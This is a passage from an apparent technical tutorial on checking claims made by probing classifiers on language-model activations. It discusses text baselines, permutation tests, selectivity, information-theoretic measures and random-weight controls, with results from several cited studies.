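The two larger models show some evidence of a signal beyond length. Mishra and colleagues also applied the probe to 84 questions that patients had posted online, each with a correct and a wrong answer that differed by at most two words in length. Word count scored 0.51 on these pairs. The probe scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 on Llama 3 8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller Gemma models. The probe may still be using another cue, because some of the wrong answers are negated versions of the correct ones, and the researchers found elsewhere that it tends to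 reject negated statements even when they are correct.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

A surface-text baseline is a classifier trained on simple features of the text, with the same labels and the same split as the probe. The simplest feature is word count, but a more common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and ignores word order. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network represents anything beyond the choice of words.

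*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used both the TF-IDF baseline and shuffled labels. It probed five language models for factors that people weigh when they assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Shuffled-label probes stayed near chance in all five models, but the paper reports that the real probes beat TF-IDF across most layers in only three: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the vocabulary of the stories may be enough to explain the real probes' results at many layers, even though the shuffled-label probes stayed near chance there too.

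A finding can also survive this comparison. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations show if the documents supplied with a question are enough to answer it. For each of 2,391 questions, they built three sets of five documents: one that contained the answer, one that did not, and one in which two documents gave conflicting answers. They kept all three versions of a question on the same side of the split.

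| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing among three classes | 0.333 |
| Probe trained on randomised labels | 0.332 |
| TF-IDF | 0.356 |
| Separate model that judges whether a text supports a claim | 0.369 |
| Probes on 16 language models | 0.69 to 0.91 |

The text baselines did so badly because of the dataset's design. Every question appears once under each label, and its other documents come from the same pool, so the vocabulary hardly differs between classes. One surface cue may remain, though, because Huq and colleagues created conflicts by copying the document with the answer and changing the answer in the copy. A probe could recognise these cases because two of the five documents are nearly identical. TF-IDF would have trouble with this cue, since the repeated words change from question to question. A baseline that measured the similarity between the five documents would test it directly.

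The baseline also needs access to all the text that could have influenced the representation. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on the activations for the generated text identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy at the best layer. Their TF-IDF baseline used only the generated text, but the activations also depended on the prompt, which stated the nationality. The probe could therefore beat the baseline by detecting the nationality named in the prompt, even if the model wrote the same way in both roles.

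No text baseline can show that a representation contains information absent from the input, because the network computes the representation from that input. Beating TF-IDF shows that the probe has access to more than word frequencies. A more powerful text classifier would be a stricter baseline, and if it were large enough, the comparison would be between two language models.

### Shuffling within groups

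A researcher can control for a surface cue in the shuffle itself, rather than in a separate test, by sorting the examples into groups that share the cue and shuffling labels only within each group. The labels then keep their connection with the cue but lose any other connection with the representations.

Suppose a probe predicts whether a patch will succeed, and that patches from the first half of a text succeed 60% of the time, while those from the second half succeed 20% of the time. With equal numbers from each half, a probe that uses only position can predict success for the first half and failure for the second, and be right 70% of the time. After an ordinary shuffle of the labels, the success rate is 40% in both halves, so no probe can have an expected accuracy above 60%. After a shuffle within each half, the position rule is still right 70% of the time. If the real probe scores 72%,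 it looks at least 12 points better than chance under the ordinary shuffle, but the shuffle within each half shows that at most two of those points need an explanation other than position.

He and colleagues used a grouped shuffle in their study of WordNet categories. Animal names might stand out because they are rarer or longer than other words, so the team grouped tokens by frequency, length and several other surface features, then shuffled the category labels within each group. They also drew random sets of tokens that matched each category on such features and trained probes to recognise these invented categories. Another probe used only the surface features, without the numbers in the matrix.

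In Pythia-160M, the probe on surface features predicted some categories well early in training, but by step 512 the real probes had a higher median accuracy. By then, 33 of the 35 categories had scored above the 95th percentile of both the grouped shuffles and the matched random sets, and by step 1,000 all 35 had. If the matrix held nothing beyond the surface features, only one or two categories should pass the 95th percentile of either comparison. This is much better evidence than accuracy falling to chance when the labels are shuffled, though the comparisons control only for the features the team thought to match.

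Data that change gradually over time need a different kind of shuffle. He and colleagues also looked for a period of training in which several measures of change in the matrix peaked together. They shifted each whole series by a random amount, which keeps its shape and breaks only its alignment with the others. Shuffling individual time points would have destroyed each measure's smooth rise and fall and made almost any real peak look remarkable. The shared peak was statistically significant in all three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04), but a similar one in OLMo-2-7B was not (p = 0.12).

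The medical study could also use a grouped shuffle. Exchanging labels only among answers of similar length would show how well a probe can do from length alone, on the same text that gave the 0.775 score.

### From repeated shuffles to a p-value

A single shuffle gives a single score, which could be high or low by luck. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the score varies when the labels carry no information, and so how unusual the real score is. If B is the number of repeats, the permutation p-value is

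p = (1 + number of randomised scores at or above the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. If the real labels are no more closely connected to the representations than the shuffled labels are, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. Without the added ones, a real score above all the shuffled scores would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

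The number of repeats limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 repeats the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the real score beats every shuffled one. With 100 repeats the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If three of the 100 shuffled scores match or beat the real score, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

A small p-value does not mean a large effect. With enough held-out data, 51% accuracy can be clearly above chance but too small an effect to be of interest. The p-value also depends on how the labels are shuffled. A probe that relies only on answer length will get a tiny p-value from ordinary shuffles and an unremarkable one from shuffles within groups of equal length. A p-value from comparing the trained network with randomly initialised ones instead tests whether training made a difference.

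### Correcting for the best layer

Searching for the best layer raises the chance of at least one false positive. With 32 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, that chance is about 81% (1 − 0.95³²). One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers this gives about 0.0016, and a permutation test needs at least 639 repeats to reach a p-value that small. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers resemble each other.

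Repeating the whole search with every shuffle and comparing the best scores is usually better. Each repeat should use the same shuffled labels for all layers. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. The same procedure works for a search over token positions, probe settings or prompts.

In the medical study, Mishra and colleagues probed every second layer, or 13 to 17 layers per model, and reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out questions for each model and style. Their figure of 0.488 for shuffled labels is an average over all layers, so it is not comparable with these best-layer scores. With shuffled labels, the best layers average 0.539 for the textbook style and 0.578 for clinical notes, and the highest single value is 0.622, for Gemma 3 4B on the patient style.

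Chance can produce scores of this size without a leak. On 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would average about 0.57. It is therefore fairer to compare the real probes with the best shuffled layers. The textbook result still holds clearly in that comparison, with 0.775 for the real labels against 0.539 for the shuffled ones. For clinical notes, the real probes average 0.631, which is 0.143 above the shuffled average across all layers but only 0.053 above the best shuffled layers. The second difference is approximate because some of the study's appendix tables use a larger test set than the main results. The study lists one shuffled score for each model and style. If each comes from a single shuffle, as the description suggests, it cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

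The method of choosing a layer also affects the study's estimate of how much AUROC the probe loses when the style changes. Picking the best layer separately for each style gives an average loss of 0.095. Picking the single layer per model that does best across all four styles gives 0.080. Picking the layer from the textbook style alone, as someone without examples of the other styles would have to, gives 0.160.

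The correction is unnecessary if the layer is chosen on one set of data and scored on another. Jackson and colleagues used 216 of their 270 texts to choose among 35 layers, then tested the chosen layer once on the remaining 54, where the probe made no errors. They also ran 100 shuffles, but only at the chosen layer, so the shuffles do not account for the search. This makes little practical difference at an accuracy of 96.8%, but it could determine whether a score of 0.60 is distinguishable from chance.

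## Is the gap between real and random labels the right measure?

Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to prefer selective probes, which do well on real labels and badly on fixed random ones. Within a year, another team advised using the most accurate probe available, however well it memorises the random labels. The two teams disagree about what a probe should measure.

### The case for the most accurate probe

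In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues take the goal of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the label and R the representation, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the representation. Suppose "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. Its tag then has an entropy of one bit, like the toss of a fair coin. A vector carries one bit of information about the tag if it determines whether "love" is a noun or a verb, and none if it only identifies the word.

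Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for a real network, but a probe's expected loss, called the cross-entropy, gives an upper limit. The loss on each example is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the closest estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to restrict a probe. In their view, a probe that has "learned the task" from a representation has found information that was already there.

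They also object that the control task gives each word type one tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem about language, so the task tests only memorising. Researchers who maximise selectivity end up choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

### Why a network cannot add information

The argument has an awkward consequence. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, any function c satisfies

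I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network calculates its representations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They almost certainly contain no less, because two different sentences will practically never produce the same vectors, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) add in *Conditional probing* that a list giving each sentence its own number would carry as much information as BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation.

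What they propose to measure instead is how much the rest of the sentence helps. A control function replaces each representation with a poorer one. Theirs replace a word's vector with one that is the same in every sentence, so that only the word type remains. The gain is the difference in information:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

A control task changes the labels and keeps the representations, whereas a control function keeps the labels and changes the representations.

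The team estimated gains for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. One control function used fastText, a collection of ready-made word vectors. The table gives their estimates, in bits, for four of the languages. Rounding explains the 0.01 discrepancy for Czech.

| Language | Task | Total uncertainty | Left by fastText | Left by BERT | Gain |
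|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | Parts of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Czech | Parts of speech | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | Parts of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| English | Dependency labels | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Korean | Dependency labels | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Czech | Dependency labels | 4.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
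| Turkish | Dependency labels | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, with the largest gain in Korean. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven. A second control function gave each word a random starting vector, which training then adjusted. BERT's part-of-speech gains over this weaker baseline ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 bits.

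Pimentel and colleagues stress that BERT's gains over fastText are small, at most about 12% of the total uncertainty. But fastText alone removed most of that total, which left little for BERT to remove. In English, BERT removed about 40% of the uncertainty that fastText left about parts of speech, and 55% of what fastText left about dependency labels.

The negative gains are a bigger problem for the theory, because it rules them out. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they cannot carry less information than the word alone. The estimates fell below zero because probes with limited training data could extract the Turkish tags more easily from fastText vectors than from BERT's. So even these powerful probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract. The team acknowledges this and urges researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but does not attempt a definition itself.

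### Do control tasks and control functions agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel's team rejected. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, as Hewitt and Liang had said. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, because their errors differ only by irrelevant terms.

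Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation and that the control function removes everything that helps predict the real labels. The published controls meet neither condition. A probe on ELMo got 92.8% of the random tags right, so those labels were not independent of the vectors. FastText vectors leave only 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English tags, so they still help predict the real labels. The proof applies to controls that draw a new label for every token and replace the representations with noise.

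The experiments are also less favourable than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They tried more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control. Those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, however, so none of the rankings agree closely. The proof concerns the cross-entropy versions of both controls, but the paper does not list the correlation between them.

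The two criteria supported similar rules of thumb. A little weight decay helped under both, and smaller probes generally did better, though a probe with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat the simplest probes.

### Ease of extraction

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the mutual-information argument by saying that probing has a different goal. They compare an encrypted document with a readable copy. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but the readable copy is more useful because someone has already decrypted it. Similarly, a network can make the information in a sentence easier to use.

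V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the largest reduction in uncertainty about a label that any probe in a set V can achieve. The researcher chooses the set, such as all linear probes. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase with processing, because a network can rearrange information into a form that a linear probe can read. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, and processing can no longer increase it.

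On this view, a linear probe tests whether the network stores the property in a linearly readable form, so its result is not an underestimate. The researcher still has to justify the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, and V-information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs to learn the property.

### How many bits do the labels take?

Voita and Titov do count the examples, in effect. They imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, known as the description length. Their online code works as follows:

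1. The two agree on a probe design, its starting weights and a training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
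5. They repeat the last two steps until all the labels have arrived, and add up the bits.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags. For simplicity, let the probe give every correct tag in a block the same probability.

| Words sent | Words the probe has trained on | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Random tags: probability | Random tags: bits |
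|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 25% | 200 | 25% | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 25% | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 71% | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 84% | 100 | 71% | 200 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 800 |

After training on all 800 words, both probes might reach the same accuracy on held-out data. The code length would still be shorter for the real tags, because their probe made good predictions earlier. Random tags take longer to learn because the probe has to memorise each word's tag separately.

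The next table shows the results for ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Code length: real | Code length: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits. On layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. On layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags, but they still take 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones.

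Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0. They describe accuracy as giving the wrong answer in eight of them, whereas code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. "Wrong" is too strong, because without context a probe can predict fixed random tags better than real ones. Code length measures something different, which is how difficult it is to reach that accuracy.

A second method, the variational code, has the sender transmit the probe's weights as well as the labels, and training removes units that don't reduce the total code length. The layer 1 probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The total code lengths were close to those of the online code. The difference in probe size is good evidence that real tags follow a simpler pattern in the representations than random tags do,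 and the researcher doesn't need to choose the size by hand.

Description length also helps explain the disagreement about ELMo's layers. Real tags have a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, and this order held across five random seeds. Selectivity favours layer 2, and so does subtracting the real code length from the random one, which gives a gap of 602 thousand bits on layer 2 and 419 thousand on layer 1. The preference for layer 2 therefore comes from comparing real labels with a control, whether the researcher measures accuracy or code length.

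The number of bits this method reports depends on the size of the dataset, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that the researcher still has to choose a family of probes. A short code also doesn't show which information the probe used, because a probe can produce one by recognising a word and recalling its most common tag.

### The random-label score depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, the probe's accuracy on that task should be about the same whichever network supplies the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* tests this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and on a copy with random weights. It compares a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method without a separate probe, in which training adjusts 200 vectors placed in front of the text and GPT-2 itself produces the tag. The table gives accuracies in per cent and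 selectivities in points.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the probe with hidden layers and 67 for prompting. On the random network, prompting was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 6.58%.

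Hewitt and Liang's premise holds only in a narrow sense. No network stores the random tags, so whatever is trained on the control task has to learn them. But some representations make the words easier to recognise than others, so control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. This matters little when a researcher compares two probes on the same vectors, but it can distort a comparison between layers or networks, as the ELMo results showed.

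The two controls also give conflicting evidence about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, but the largest drop in real accuracy when the network is random. The researchers trust the second result and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. That is hard to reconcile with the 74% of random tags it memorised on the trained network. The added vectors change the calculations inside GPT-2, so the trained network may have helped with the memorising. The researchers also acknowledge that noise in a random network may prevent the vectors from learning anything. In that case, a low score on the random network would not show that prompting reads the trained network faithfully.

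### Giving the probe the word in advance

Hewitt and colleagues compare layers more directly. They give the probe the word's identity and measure what the representation adds, rather than using random tags to estimate how far a probe could rely on word identity. They train one probe on a baseline, such as ELMo's layer 0 vector for the word, and another on the baseline joined with the representation. Conditional probing performance is the second probe's score minus the first's.

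Suppose a probe can get 90 of 100 tags right from word identity alone, and a layer encodes only the information needed for the other ten, which depend on context. A probe on that layer alone might score 20. Subtracting the baseline's 90 gives −70, even though the layer contains useful information that the baseline lacks. A probe given both the baseline and the layer could score 100, so conditional probing credits the layer with ten tags. This joint probe can also ignore the layer if it contains nothing useful, which makes negative results like those for Turkish much less likely.

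They applied this to ELMo using linear probes. The table shows how many bits each layer provides beyond layer 0, first with separate probes and then with conditional probing.

| Property | Separate: layer 1 | Separate: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
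| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1's lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of the lead came from easier access to word identity. Layer 1 still comes out ahead, but the figures have only two decimals and no error ranges, so a difference of 0.01 bits may mean nothing.

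The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers. With separate probes, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word faded, while information from context lasted into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the trend.

### Selectivity in recent work

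Studies from 2026 still use selectivity, though not always for its original purpose. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the loss responded to changes along the directions that a probe uses, throughout the training of the Pythia models. They then subtracted the same measure for a probe trained on random labels. This control is meant to vary with the network, because a model's vectors may become easier or harder to memorise from during training, and subtracting it is a way to remove that variation.

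*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measures selectivity against two controls. The first gives each position a fixed random label, and the second shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with mean differences in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Readers need to know which control a study used to interpret its selectivity figures.

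*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows that the original comparison can still expose misleading probe scores. The paper is about function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming an object's colour. In all six models, probes with hidden layers had the right colour among their top ten predictions at least 82% of the time. But control probes did as well or better in every model, so the high scores were not evidence that the activations encoded colour.

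The study goes too far when it treats the tie as support for the claim that no decoder it tried could recover the task from the activations. A probe that memorises well will score highly on random labels whether or not the network encodes colour. Many objects also have one usual colour, which makes the real task as easy to memorise as the control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws the more careful conclusion that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell what the probe used.

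They are less careful about high selectivity, which they take to indicate that the representation encodes the property. A probe could also achieve high selectivity by using a surface cue unrelated to remembered words. They recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, comparing with random representations and considering description length, and they do not treat any one of these measures as the best.

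Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that counts against always choosing the most powerful probe. Sutter's team studied mappings between a network's activations and a proposed account of how the network computes its output. If the mapping is allowed to be complex enough, even a randomly initialised network can appear to match the account.

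## What can a probe read from a network with random weights?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but a probe can often predict parts of speech, sentiment and other properties from its representations. To find out how much of a result doesn't depend on learned weights, researchers repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but wholly or partly random weights, and compare the two results. The second result is called a random-weights baseline.

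### Why random layers pass information on

A language model starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A random embedding carries no information about the token's meaning, but it is the same every time the token occurs and differs from every other token's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random vectors of 768 numbers, the length that the standard version of BERT uses, it averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The random embeddings of different tokens are therefore almost perpendicular, so each one identifies its token.

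The later layers erase little of the token's identity. Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them, so different tokens stay distinguishable. In transformers, the architecture of BERT, GPT-2 and most current language models, each layer also adds its output to the vector it received, so the embedding carries through directly. The vectors also retain information about position. BERT adds a different vector for each place in the text, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, carries traces of earlier words forward. Those traces also give each vector some information about the neighbouring words.

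Random layers can't make the vectors of related words more similar. In a trained network, "table" and "chair" tend to have similar vectors, so a probe that has learned the tag of one will often get the other right. In a fully random network, "table" is no closer to "chair" than to "of", so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately and needs enough labelled text to cover most of the words.

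*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches trained and random versions of three recent language models for small groups of activations that signal some feature of a token. The AUROC scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights and between 0.76 and 0.84 with trained ones. The paper argues that the random networks score above the chance level of 0.5 because similar embeddings stay similar after passing through random layers. This explanation requires embeddings with meaningful similarities, which random embeddings don't have. Selecting the best of many activations could also push the scores above 0.5, as it does with shuffled labels.

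### Which weights should be random?

Researchers use the term "random network" for several baselines, which answer different questions.

| Version | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture | How much comes from the input and the architecture alone? |
| Embeddings kept | Architecture and trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the trained embeddings? |
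| Weights at the start of training | Architecture and this network's own starting point | What did this training run change? |
| Random weights matched in scale | Architecture and the typical size of the trained weights | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their size? |

Suppose a probe scores 90% on a trained network, 85% when only the embeddings are trained, and 70% when all the weights are random. Training raised the score by 20 points, but only five of those points came from training the layers. A researcher who ran only the fully random control might attribute all 20 to the layers.

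Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe comparing a model with its own random initialisation as a simple way to bring the training process into interpretability. The starting weights are usually a random draw, so on average they should give about the same score as a fresh draw, but using them lets the researcher follow the same network through training. If training began from another network's trained weights, as in fine-tuning, the comparison measures only what the fine-tuning changed.

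The scale of the weights affects how much a random layer changes its input. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and draws the weight matrices of the later layers from a normal distribution with mean zero and an adjustable standard deviation. The usual default standard deviation for the models it studies is 0.02. In a transformer, layers with very small weights add almost nothing to the embedding, so the probe reads mostly the embedding itself. Layers with large weights can add enough to obscure the embedding.

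Random networks also have biases. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed random sequences of tokens to small untrained transformers and recorded which token each predicted would come next. The most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as expected by chance. A researcher who uses a single random network may therefore be measuring that network's particular biases, so several networks make a safer baseline.

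In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues list further null models, including partially trained networks and random rotations of the representations. A random rotation mixes all the activations together, which makes it useful for testing claims about individual activations. It doesn't work as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

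### Untrained LSTMs and parts of speech

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) was an early study of this baseline. It compared an untrained bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards, with LSTMs trained on four tasks: predicting words, translating English into German, predicting nearby sentences and reproducing the input. All the untrained network's weights, including the embeddings, were random.

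The probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe in detail how a word can combine with its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all of the roughly 40,000 labelled sentences, and then on 10% and 1% of them. As a baseline, they also gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table compares this baseline with the better of two untrained networks and a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. Accuracies are in per cent, and each network's figure comes from the better of its two LSTM layers.

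| Probe's training data | Tags: most frequent | Tags: untrained | Tags: trained | Supertags: most frequent | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. Its random embeddings alone scored 79.5%, so mixing in context made the task harder. Mixing changes a word's vector from one sentence to the next, which makes the word harder for a probe trained on few examples to recognise.

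Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they gave probes the vector for one word and trained them to identify another word a few places away, from a set of about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better at this on the untrained networks than on any trained one. If the probes relied only on the identity of nearby words, the untrained networks should also have led at tagging, but they did not. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the best of the trained networks represent grammatical information in a form the probe can use.

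That is a good argument against memorised neighbours as the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish grammar from a more general tendency to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. With 1% of the data, the language model's embeddings, which don't depend on the sentence, scored 89.7%, about ten points more than the random ones. With all the data, the two scored almost the same.

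Training a network can also lower a probe's score. When probes were trained on all the data, every LSTM trained to reproduce its input scored below the untrained network on parts of speech, and the best of them reached 93.1%. With 1% of the data, they all scored higher than the untrained network's LSTM layers. A large probe dataset mostly tests whether the information is available, while a small one tests how easily a probe can learn to use it, so neither gives the "true" ranking. Voita and Titov's description length reflects both.

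Earlier work on translation models had found that the first layer was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in their untrained networks, where probes scored 93.8% on the first layer and about 90.5% on the second. Part of the first layer's lead in trained models may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training.

Other architectures give very different baselines. In *Probing via Prompting*, probes on GPT-2 with random weights got fewer than half of the part-of-speech tags right. The data and probes differed from Zhang and Bowman's, so the gap has several possible causes, but a baseline from one architecture can't be used for another.

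### When accuracy is almost the same

As a baseline, Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's layer 0 embeddings through an untrained bidirectional LSTM. A linear probe on the LSTM's output scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's layer 2. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained LSTM's output and 97.0% on layer 2.

The linear probe's accuracy was nearly the same on the untrained network (96.3%) and layer 2 (96.6%), so accuracy alone doesn't show that layer 2 adds anything about parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on layer 2. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 75.7% and 65.2%, so the probe was about ten points less accurate at memorising random tags from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on layer 2 can't rely on word identity as it can on the untrained network,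 and must use something that emerged in training.

The first half of this claim is too strong, because a probe that gets 65% of random tags right can still identify many words. The second half is plausible. Layer 2 gives almost the same accuracy on real tags even though words are harder to identify from it, so it probably contains other information that makes up for the loss. We can't tell from the selectivity scores what that information is.

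On dependencies, probes were considerably less accurate with the untrained network. The bilinear probe found the right word to attach to in 79.9% of cases for the untrained network, 84.5% for layer 2 and 89.7% for layer 1. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.5%, 89.5% and 92.5%, in the same order. Knowing which words are present is less helpful here, because the task depends on how the words in a particular sentence relate to each other.

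### One trained network against a hundred random ones

With only one or two random networks, a researcher can't tell how much the baseline varies. In an appendix to a revised version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues compare trained models with 100 random networks in each of three experiments. They calculate a permutation p-value with random networks in place of shuffled labels. They also measure effect sizes relative to both the random networks and guessing.

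| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Location of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | BERT | Pythia-160m |
| Data | 1,000 sentences from film reviews | 500 sentences from the CoNLL-2003 collection | Place names with latitude and longitude |
| Input to the probe | Average over each sentence's tokens | One vector per token | Average over each name's tokens |
| Random part | Whole network | Whole network | All layers after the embeddings |
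| Layers above the random networks | None | Middle layers | Final layers |

All three use linear probes and tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest.

On sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 0.05 threshold, this means that for each layer at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one. The effect size rose towards the later layers, so the trained network may have an advantage that this experiment could not establish.

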